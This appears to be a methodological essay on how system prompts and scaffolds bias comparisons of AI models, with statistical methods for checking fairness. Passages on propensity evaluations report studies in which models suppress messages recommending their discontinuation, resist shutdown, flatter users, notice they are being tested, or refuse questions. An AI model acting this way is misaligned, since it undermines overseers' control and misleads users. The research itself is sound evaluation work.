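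*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results. Across three scaffolds, scores varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a model solved a task, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. GLM and Kimi solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores had little room to vary.

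The studies by Liu and Han and by Dan and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary bug fixing than the earlier single-run comparisons, but they don't rule out large effects on longer and more varied work, where one hanging command or cut-off response can make a model fail the whole task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench tasks could run for eight hours.

### A common scaffold or the vendor's product

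A minimal common scaffold is the best way to find out which model does better with the same instructions and tools. That matters to a company building its own agent, because it will supply the scaffold itself. But a minimal scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. PI, which offers four simple tools, produced the widest gaps between Claude and GPT.

Using one vendor's product to test every model is a riskier way to standardise. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 research tasks, with Claude Code as the shared scaffold. The models' ranking did not change when each used its own vendor's scaffold or when all three used OpenCode. But GPT's average score rose by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055 in their own vendors' scaffolds, and both rose by nearly as much in OpenCode. Claude Code may therefore have slightly lowered the scores of Anthropic's rivals.

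Testing each vendor's own product gives buyers the comparison they need to choose between subscriptions. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* scores Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 at 58 and Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra at 53. The comparison can't show how much of the 5-point difference comes from the models, for the same reason that chatbot scores can't.

Epoch AI recommends products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capabilities, but the 2026 evidence only partly supports the assumption that a model performs best in its vendor's own product. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of Li, Zhou and colleagues' three benchmarks, while Codex was never GPT's best. METR (2026), a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared both products with its own general scaffolds and found no significant advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for Codex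 with GPT-5.

METR suggests that the products do no better because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. An evaluator looking for a model's highest score should therefore try several scaffolds rather than rely on the vendor's choice, just as they would try different prompts when fitting them to each model.

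Epoch AI reduces the conflict by offering models a choice of editing tools within a common scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, every model gets a command line, a text editor in the style Anthropic uses and a patching tool in the style OpenAI uses. Epoch AI also reports runs in Claude Code and Codex. Offering both editing tools seems fairer than offering a single one that only one developer trained its model to use, though models from other developers may know neither format well.

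Results from the two kinds of test need separate labels. Vals AI runs most models on its leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, but its 79.6% score for Composer 2.5 comes from the command-line product of Cursor, the model's developer. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same score in mini-SWE-agent. This tie doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because it compares a product with a model in a minimal scaffold.

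## Comparing how models behave rather than what they can do

Evaluators may disagree about which prompts and scaffolds to use in a test of coding or chemistry, but they agree that a higher score is better. It is less clear what counts as a better result in a propensity evaluation, which tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users, favours one political side, refuses harmless requests or acts against people's wishes. Evaluators can look for the prompt that brings out the most chemistry knowledge, but the prompt that brings out the most caution is not necessarily the best one, because a model can be too cautious.

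Evaluators disagree about which system prompt is fair when comparing how models behave. Some give every model the same prompt, as they would in a capability test. Others use each developer's own prompt, because the instructions that keep a chatbot well behaved are part of the product people use. Still others vary the instructions and study how behaviour changes, since a single prompt may reveal little about how a model generally behaves.

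### Too little and too much

Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this example to introduce a formula for propensities. Each question has a band of suitable risk aversion, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If θ is the model's own level, then:

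probability of a good choice = A × 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − l)) × 1 / (1 + e^−a(u − θ))

The probability peaks in the middle of the band and falls on both sides. The constant a sets how steeply it falls, and A makes the peak equal to 1. If u is infinite, the last factor disappears and a model can't have too much of the trait. The result is the kind of formula that PromptEval uses for templates.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them open, on four tendencies, changing only the system prompt. Seven prompts asked for levels of a trait from −3 to +3, and an eighth condition had no system prompt. Without a system prompt, the models' risk aversion ranged from −2.79 (extremely risk-seeking) for Llama 3.2 to +1.10 for a small DeepSeek model. With the prompts, most models' measured levels rose steadily with the requested ones, with correlations of 0.9 or more. For sociability,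 however, the correlation was 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.12 for Nvidia's Nemotron, compared with 0.99 for Llama 3.3.

A propensity test is supposed to find the differences between models that appear without a system prompt. Under a shared prompt that asks for an outgoing assistant, the scores also depend on how closely each model follows that request. Even if two models both have correlations of 0.99, their scores may shift by different amounts, because a correlation measures how regular the change is, not its size.

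### The prompt as part of the situation

The system prompt mostly explains the task in a capability test, but in a propensity test it can give the model a goal, a role or a rule against the conduct the evaluator wants to measure.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI measured how much such contents matter. They built 11 simulated situations in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as marking a security alert as spam or suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They independently varied 12 features of these situations, some of them in the system prompt, and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models by four developers.

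Three of the four largest effects came from instructions: giving the model a goal, telling it not to act in ways humans wouldn't approve of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. The fourth came from a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it. When stating a goal or adding a conflict had a large effect, it raised the rate of misconduct 92% of the time. An evaluator who writes "act independently" into a shared prompt, perhaps only to stop models asking questions, may therefore change the test's result.

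Järviniemi and colleagues express these effects as changes in odds. Doubling the odds of misconduct raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to about 50%. If a shared prompt doubles the odds for two models with those rates, the gap between them grows from 32 percentage points to 48, but the same model still behaves worse.

Models can react differently to the same change in their surroundings. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the situations, misconduct rose among Anthropic's models, fell among Meta's and hardly changed among Google's. The same kind of interaction makes a shared prompt favour one model, though the change here was not specifically to the system prompt.

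A shared prompt can also remove a developer's safeguard. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views evenly, and also instructs it to do so in the system prompt of the Claude.ai chatbot. Anthropic finds that this prompt can make a substantial difference. An evaluator who replaces it keeps the effect of the training but loses that of the instruction. The results would misrepresent the chatbot, though not an application whose builder has also replaced Anthropic's prompt.

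It is hard to choose a neutral system prompt just by reading it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of models that, after special training, sometimes claimed to be Hitler. They did so 31% of the time without a system prompt, 69% with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and never with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character. On a broader set of questions, the same models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% with various prompts, in no clear pattern. Ordinary models may be much steadier, since these had unusual training. But an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which harmless-looking sentence will affect its answers.

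### PersistBench and its three system prompts

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. It puts these memories in the system prompt, as such chatbots usually do. It has 200 cases that test for flattery, 200 that test whether irrelevant personal details leak into an answer, and 100 in which the model should use what it remembers. In one case, the user runs a motorcycle club and wrongly believes that ordinary car oil suits every bike. When asked to write the oil-change section of a maintenance guide, one model recommended car oil to all the club's new members.

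All 18 models received the same system prompt, modelled on ChatGPT's. It specifies a proactive assistant with gentle humour and describes several tools. Each model answered each flattery and leakage case three times, and failed the case if any answer was bad. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for flattery. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% for leakage and 59% for flattery, possibly because a ChatGPT-style prompt suits OpenAI's models.

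To check whether the system prompt mattered, the researchers re-tested five models with shortened prompts in the style of Gemini's and Claude's. They changed only the prompt and used a subset of 50 samples (apparently 50 of each kind, since every rate is a multiple of 2%). The table shows how often each model leaked irrelevant details.

| Model | ChatGPT-style prompt | Gemini-style prompt | Claude-style prompt |
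|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 52% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74% | 64% | 64% |

Pulipaka and colleagues found no systematic effect, and the averages for the three prompts (48%, 45% and 49%) support this. There is also no sign that models do better with a prompt in their own developer's style. GPT-5.2 leaked least under all three prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst with the Claude-style prompt on leakage, flattery and the use of helpful memories.

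A prompt effect that shifted every model equally would cancel out of a comparison. The prompts affect the comparison only if they shift some models more than others, and 50 samples are too few to tell whether they do. At a failure rate near 50%, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so if the results under two prompts were independent, chance alone could easily change one model's rate by up to 20 points. The researchers used the same cases each time, which makes the comparison more precise. But if a fifth of the cases changed outcome at random, the margin of error would still be about 12 points for the change in one model's rate and 18 points for the change in the gap between two models.

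Switching from the ChatGPT-style prompt to the Claude-style one cut the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast from 36 points to 14. This is the largest change among the ten pairs of models, so it may well be partly due to chance, but it could also reflect a real interaction between prompt and model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick swapped ranks under the Gemini-style prompt, but by margins that chance could easily produce.

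The re-test can rule out large effects, such as a prompt cutting a model's leakage from 60% to 20%. On flattery, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed all 50 cases under all three prompts, which puts their true failure rates above about 93%. But a case counted as failed if even one of three answers was bad. This pushes rates towards 100%, where differences between prompts can't show. In the main test, for example, GPT-5.2's flattery rate was 36% with one answer per case and 59% with three.

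All three prompts were also general-purpose. In a separate experiment on five models, the researchers added rules about memories to the system prompt, including warnings not to treat a user's opinions as facts. The more elaborate rules worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still flattered users at high rates. A shared prompt with such rules would have widened the lead of the first two models. This experiment is stronger evidence for an interaction between prompt and model than the re-test is against one, because its rules concern the behaviour that the benchmark measures.

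The evaluator can't just choose the prompt with the fewest failures either. A prompt telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced flattery and leakage but also suppressed helpful uses of memory. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro show the same trade-off without that prompt. GPT-4o leaked in 13% of cases but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%, while Gemini 3 Pro leaked in 59.5% and failed on helpful memories in 4%.

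### A political comparison with mixed system prompts

Anthropic compared its own models with four competitors in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well. The system prompts and reasoning settings differed between companies.

| Model | System prompt | Reasoning | Even-handedness |
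|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Lowest setting | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | On | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | Off | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | Off | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | Low | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | Not stated | 66% |

Anthropic's policy was to include system prompts where they were publicly available. Both Claude models had instructions to be even-handed, which is the quality being tested, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The evaluation therefore compared the models neither under one prompt nor as products. Gemini's first place is more impressive because no system prompt helped it.

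Anthropic concedes that it could not keep all factors constant, that differences in configuration might affect the results, and that system prompts can "appreciably influence" even-handedness. It still concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more even-handed than GPT-5. The 5-point gap between them is small enough for a prompt to matter. In the Stanford comparison of APIs and chatbots, published system prompts moved the average scores of two later GPT models by 3 and 6 points, although on different tests. Llama scored 28 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap that is much harder to explain by prompting, especially as Llama had its own prompt.

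Anthropic also tested Claude with extended reasoning turned on, which did not significantly improve its results. It then regraded a sample of the answers with GPT-5. The resulting model scores correlated at 0.86 with those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that, when grading, Claude puts more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers in a pair match in substance and presentation.

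Two graders' scores can have a correlation of 0.86 and still rank the models differently. One of the six models scored 23 points below the next, so graders can correlate well just by agreeing about that model. The top four are within 3 points of one another, and Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by more than its confidence intervals suggest. None of the checks changed the system prompts, so they can't show whether the ranking would stay the same if all six models had the same system prompt or none. Anthropic published its test questions and grading prompts and invited others to try different configurations.

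OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model. It says OpenAI accessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact "apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because it knew its own models much better. Relaxing the safeguards makes sense for studying the models themselves, but the results don't describe the services customers use.

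### Matching the prompt to the claim

Much of the disagreement about fair prompts goes away once an evaluator says what the result is meant to show. To claim that one model flatters users less than another *under a particular system prompt*, an evaluator only needs to give both models that prompt and publish it in full. PersistBench supports claims of this kind for its ChatGPT-style prompt. They are useful to a company that plans to deploy a similar prompt, even though another prompt might reverse the order.

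A claim about how models behave *as deployed* requires testing them with each developer's current prompt, filters, memory and other software. Testing the product itself is safer than rebuilding it, especially for flattery, for which the Stanford researchers found the largest gap between API and chatbot. Anthropic's comparison can't support such a claim for all six models, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the instructions used in their chatbots.

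A claim about a model's general tendency is the most ambitious kind, and no single system prompt can support it. Even an empty system prompt is only one situation, and one that chatbot users rarely encounter. The evaluator needs many system prompts with different goals, roles and rules, and should give the same set to every model. Unlike in a capability test, part of the aim is to learn how behavior varies between these situations.

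Järviniemi and colleagues argue for studying how behaviour changes across situations rather than how often it occurs. Suppose one model resists being shut down less often than others. It may be less inclined to preserve itself, or just less inclined to interfere with any procedure that people have set up. Repeating the test under one prompt can't separate these explanations. The evaluator could also test cases in which interfering could not prevent the shutdown. If the model interferes less in those cases, that would point to self-preservation.

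*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers materials for a similar approach to 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to conformity. An evaluator uses system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and estimates its level from its answers. The materials are still rough. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended band of suitable levels, and GPT-5.1 estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. It matched both ends exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. On a seven-level scale, an error of one level could hide a real difference between two models.

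Models are hard to compare even with a varied set of prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it particularly difficult to draw conclusions about differences between models, because the models differ in ability, training and awareness of their situation. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, they found remarks about being tested most often in recent Claude models. If an artificial system prompt makes only one of two models suspect a test, the models face different apparent situations despite sharing a prompt.

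The way evaluators develop such tests can also bias them against one model. Misconduct was so rare in the first versions of the UK AISI situations that the researchers revised them until it appeared. Revising them against a single model might have selected the situations in which that model behaves worst, making comparisons with other models unfair. The researchers instead tried each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This reduces the bias, but the finished situations are still more provocative than ordinary use.

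An average over system prompts may be the wrong summary when the potential harm is serious. A model that misbehaves seriously under one plausible system prompt in a hundred can have a better average than a model with frequent minor lapses and still be more dangerous to deploy. An evaluator concerned with such harm should report the highest rate of misbehavior found under any prompt as well as the average, and should search equally hard for prompts that cause misbehavior in each model before ranking the models.

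## How to check whether a common prompt is fair

An evaluator who plans to rank models under one system prompt can test whether that prompt favours any of them. In order of increasing effort, the evaluator can read what each model receives, count the answers that cannot be scored, repeat the comparison under other prompts, estimate the interaction between model and prompt, and report whether the ranking stays the same across prompts. The first two checks need no statistics and can reveal faults that later analysis could not fix.

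### Reading the inputs

The evaluator should save the finished string that each model's chat template produces and compare the strings. This will reveal a default prompt that one template inserted, a wrong date, a missing system turn or a reasoning setting left at medium. An online service usually hides the finished string, so the evaluator can save only the request, the model version, the date and any token count the service returns. An unexpectedly high count can mean that the provider added text.

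The system prompt also needs checking against the answer key. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using short system prompts to control the answer format. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the system prompt asked for a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed this instruction could not get those questions right, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

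A system prompt can also interfere with the trait being tested. One fairness benchmark in the same study tests whether models treat groups of people differently when they should. Its system prompt told the models that the law forbids taking any protected characteristic into account, so the scores depend partly on how strictly each model follows the system prompt.

### Answers that fail to score

For each model, the evaluator should record how often it refused, how often the grader found no answer, and how often the answer broke the requested format. If any of these rates differs between models, the prompt may be unfair.

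Desai and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on Civil Comments, in which a model judges whether an online comment is toxic. They tested one small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, both without a system prompt and with one that told it to respond only with "True" or "False". They also varied the number of worked examples, giving the model zero, two or four.

Without a system prompt or examples, the model gave almost no answers that the grader could read. Adding examples reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. With the system prompt, nearly every answer was readable even without examples, and accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the number of examples. Half of the examples were labelled "True", and without the system prompt the model's answers moved towards that proportion, although only 10.8% of the comments in the data are "True".

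One sentence in a system prompt can thus decide whether a model earns any score. The experiment can't show whether that sentence is fair, because judging fairness requires at least two models. If a second model answered in one word without the instruction, leaving the instruction out would penalise Phi-3.5 Mini for its format alone. The evaluator needs the same figures for every model compared. Accuracy on this benchmark also needs a baseline, since a program that always answers "False" would score 89.2%.

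The rules for handling unreadable answers and refusals matter too. Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer. If a longer response would probably have contained a valid answer, they asked again, until fewer than 10% of a model's answers were unreadable. They excluded a score only if more than 75% of the answers remained unreadable. They counted refusals as wrong on questions that had a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so it could not have scored above 33.4% whatever it knew. Its score is therefore misleading as a measure of knowledge, though reasonable as a measure of what the model will tell a user.

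An evaluator can easily calculate how much unreadable answers could affect a ranking. Suppose unreadable answers are marked wrong, and model A scores 70% with 2% of its answers unreadable, while model B scores 66% with 10% unreadable. Depending on what those answers contain, A's true score is between 70% and 72%, and B's is between 66% and 76%. The evaluator can't tell which model scored higher until they read those answers or fix the parser.

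Comparing a ranking with one from another laboratory's set-up can also reveal format problems. Desai and colleagues had three models and 14 benchmarks in common with HELM, which puts worked examples in the prompt. The average correlation between their scores and HELM's was 0.25 on four benchmarks with free-text answers and 0.74 on the other ten. Three models are very few for a correlation, and HELM used a different temperature, but the models' answers support the researchers' view that format caused the poor agreement on the four. On Dyck, a test of matching brackets, Llama 2 70B gave no answers the grader could read. The researchers dropped all four benchmarks from their main analysis.

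### Other prompts for the same test

If the answers are scored correctly, the evaluator can repeat the comparison under several neutral system prompts and, for each vendor, one written in the style of that vendor's own. Every model should receive every prompt.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends using six to ten paraphrases, fixing the grading criteria first, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection. The advice is for instructions given to models that grade language learners' writing, but the reasons also apply to system prompts. Wordings that change the task make the prompt's effect look larger than it is, and the effect can be missed if the wordings are nearly identical. A neutral set of system prompts might contain an empty message, one plain sentence and several rewordings of the evaluator's own instructions.

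The vendor-style prompts test whether models do better with instructions like their own developers'. For two models from different vendors:

own-style advantage = ½ × [(A under A's style − A under B's style) + (B under B's style − B under A's style)]

Each model and each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their average effects cancel and leave the interaction. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the PersistBench re-test, for example, the interaction is ½ × [(12 − 8) + (50 − 38)] = 8, meaning that leakage was on average 8 points higher when the prompt was in the style of the model's own vendor. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance.

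The evaluator should report results from vendor-style prompts separately from the average over neutral prompts. Vendor-style prompts are chosen deliberately, so they are good for exposing favouritism but are a poor sample of ordinary prompts.

### A small lead under five prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on the same questions under five neutral system prompts. A's score minus B's is +3, +1, −2, +4 and −1 points. A leads under three prompts and B under two. The mean lead is 1 point, and the wording spread, from the lowest difference to the highest, is 6 points. The evaluator can estimate the average lead over similar prompts as follows:

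1. Subtract the mean from each difference, which leaves 2, 0, −3, 3 and −2.
2. Square these numbers, add them up and divide by four, one less than the number of prompts. This gives a variance of 26 / 4 = 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2.55.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √5 to get the standard error of the mean, 1.14.
4. Multiply by 2.776, the value from the t distribution for a 95% interval with four degrees of freedom. This gives a margin of 3.2.

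The interval runs from about −2.2 to 4.2. Because it includes zero, the evaluator has not established that A leads across prompts. If the mean stayed at 1 point and the differences kept varying this much, the evaluator would need about 28 prompts to exclude zero. The difference on a single new prompt is even more uncertain, with a 95% prediction interval from −6.8 to 8.8.

The calculation assumes that the five prompts are a random sample of the prompts the claim covers, and that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution. Evaluators rarely draw prompts at random. If one person wrote all five in a similar style, the differences probably vary less than they would across prompts from many authors, and the interval is too narrow. Without a random sample, it is safest to limit the claim to those five prompts.

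Some of the variation may not come from the prompts. If the difference varied across repeated runs under one prompt with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the five results would be no evidence of an interaction. If that standard deviation were 1.5 points, the variance between runs would be 2.25, and the interaction's estimated variance would be 6.5 − 2.25 = 4.25, a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

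The interval also does not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Every prompt used the same questions, so a set that happened to suit A would raise all five differences without increasing the spread between them. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions and new prompts has to estimate both kinds of variation at once.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model does this by extending the earlier decomposition of scores to single questions:

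score = overall mean + model + question + prompt + (model × question) + (model × prompt) + (prompt × question) + noise

Some effects are fixed and others random. A fixed effect gives each level its own estimate, which suits the models, because the evaluator wants to compare these particular ones. A random effect treats the levels as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. This suits questions and prompts if the conclusion should extend beyond the ones in the test. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula is:

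`score ~ model + (1|question) + (1|prompt) + (1|model:question) + (1|model:prompt) + (1|prompt:question)`

The software estimates one variance for each term in brackets. The `model:prompt` variance is the one relevant to whether a common prompt is fair. If the evaluator runs each combination more than once, they can add a three-way term and separate its variance from run-to-run noise.

For right-or-wrong answers, a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) adds up the same kinds of effect in log-odds and converts the total into a probability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) applies this method to benchmark results. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the work used data from 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In many cases the GLMM gave more precise estimates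 than current methods, but it required more assumptions.

NIST's example splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly on the table task than on the argument task, but their results varied more between questions. To check a common prompt, the evaluator has to add the prompt and its interactions to a statistical model of this kind.

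Leaving out the interactions makes the output easy to misread. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) used a model with main effects only, and warns that the residual contains interactions as well as variation between repeated runs. An evaluator who mistook such a residual for random noise could miss the unfairness they were checking for.

NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second. The same distinction applies to prompts. In the example, A's measured lead over the five prompts is 1 point. With enough questions and runs, the evaluator could firmly establish that A leads on those five prompts, but whether it leads across all similar prompts would remain in doubt.

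### Why more questions don't settle it

When two models get the same questions and prompts, some sources of variation cancel out of the difference between their scores. Others shrink only if the evaluator collects more of the relevant kind of data.

| Source of variation | What it means | Effect on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A question is hard for every model | Cancels |
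| Prompt | A prompt suits every model | Cancels |
| Prompt × question | A prompt helps every model on certain questions | Cancels |
| Model × question | Models find different questions hard | Shrinks with more questions |
| Model × prompt | Models respond differently to a prompt | Shrinks only with more prompts |
| Run-to-run noise | The same model answers differently when asked again | Shrinks with more questions, prompts or runs |

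Suppose the model-by-prompt interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points for each model, and the difference between two models on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.5, or 50 points. If the two models' interactions are independent, they contribute √2 × 2 = 2.8 points to the standard error of the gap under one shared prompt. The total standard error is 4.5 points with 200 questions and still 2.9 with 20,000, because adding questions doesn't reduce the part due to the prompt. Collecting the same 20,000 answers per model from 2,000 questions under ten prompts gives a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

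*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows how this can mislead. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and varied the judge model and the judge's prompt but not the tested models' system prompts. The aim was to estimate the average result over three judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt included that average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed each interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

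The same paper reanalysed the scores of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. The intervals separated none after the reanalysis accounted for scaffolds helping some models more than others, an interaction with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With an interaction that large, one model would have to lead another by nearly 10 points in a single scaffold before the interaction alone became an unlikely explanation. A scaffold includes more than a system prompt, so that threshold is probably too high when only the system prompt changes.

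Repeating runs helps even less than adding questions. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a grading model's repeated ratings under one prompt agreed almost perfectly. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1 that counts differences between prompts and between grading models as error, one rating scored 0.74 and the average of five repeated ratings scored 0.78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two grading models scored 0.88.

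On some benchmarks, the choice of questions contributes more error than the choice of prompts. In the MMLU experiment in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in a model's estimated score, and the best plan used all 200 available questions before adding prompts. But that result is for a single model's score. When two models answer the same questions, much of the question variance cancels, so prompts can account for a larger share of the error in the difference between their scores.

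### Measurement invariance

The statistical checks so far treat a score as a number to be compared. A claim that one model knows more chemistry than another goes further, because it assumes that the test measures chemistry in the same way for both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the definition that Meredith published in 1993:

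F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every ability level y and every group g

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the underlying ability, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Among models of equal ability, each pattern of answers must be equally likely in every group.

Researchers often test weaker versions with a linear model of each answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the result on question i depends on ability, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. Metric invariance requires each question's loading to be the same in every group, and scalar invariance requires the same of its baseline too. Suppose a system prompt causes formatting errors in one family of models, which lowers its baseline by 5 points on every question. A model from that family then scores 65, while an equally able model from another family scores 70. The loadings are still equal,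 so the test is metrically invariant, but the scores wrongly suggest a difference in ability. This is why *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before researchers interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in the trait.

Personality tests show how invariance can fail between humans and language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models questionnaires written for people. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted, and their answers did not follow the five-factor pattern found in people. The 2026 paper argues that researchers can't assume invariance between language models either, since developers fine-tune them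 to different degrees on different data.

An invariance test can compare model families that share one prompt, or prompts given to the same models. If a prompt makes every question harder for every model by the same amount, invariance fails between prompts, but comparing models under either prompt is still fair. A prompt is unfair when it changes the relation between ability and score for one family but not for another.

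Few benchmarks could pass a strict invariance test. A leaderboard doesn't need to pass one if it is used only to show that one model scored higher than another on a particular dataset under a particular prompt. The 2026 paper accepts such rankings but argues against treating them as measurements of a trait such as intelligence.

### Questions that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a violation of invariance in a single question. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) defines it as a question having different statistical properties for groups with the same level of ability. A DIF analysis flags questions that are unusually hard or easy for one group after allowing for the group's overall performance.

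The Mantel-Haenszel method uses total scores to match models of similar ability. The evaluator sorts the models into bands by total score, compares the odds of a correct answer inside each band, and combines the results:

odds ratio = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

In band k, Aₖ and Bₖ are the numbers of right and wrong answers from one family, Cₖ and Dₖ are those from all other models, and Nₖ is the total. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. Suppose that, among models scoring 60–65% overall, 2 of 10 from one family answer a question correctly, compared with 24 of 30 others. The ratio for that band is (2 × 6) / (8 × 24), or about 0.06, so the question is worth checking. Perhaps the shared prompt requires an answer format that this family rarely uses. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) applied the Mantel-Haenszel method across model families on MMLU.

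Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, demonstrated a related method with languages as the groups. They varied the language of the questions, not the system prompt. They gave 102 models 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models 400 MMLU questions in each of seven. Then they looked for questions whose difficulty shifted relative to English:

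1. They estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each language, using the Rasch formula that PromptEval applies to templates.
2. They took the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors, and used them to put the two languages on a common scale. This removes the general difficulty of a language.
3. They calculated how far each remaining question had shifted on the common scale, and tested whether the shift was larger than chance would produce.
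4. They adjusted for testing many questions at once, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged questions should be false alarms.

On average, the method flagged 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions. On both benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points for flagged questions. The share of MMLU questions flagged ranged from 21% to 69% across languages and was highest for Swahili. Translation changes much more than rewording a system prompt does, so there is no reason to expect similar rates for prompts. But the results show that the method can find uneven effects that a total score would hide.

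An evaluator could adapt the analysis by comparing system prompts instead of languages, separately for each model family. If a question becomes harder under a new prompt for only one family, the prompt probably affects that family differently, and reading the family's answers may show why.

DIF can detect a prompt that handicaps a model family on certain questions, but not one that handicaps it equally on all of them. A uniform handicap also lowers the family's total scores, so matching on total score makes its models look less able. Anchor questions have the same problem when the prompt affects them as much as the rest. Re-running the models under other prompts can detect a uniform handicap.

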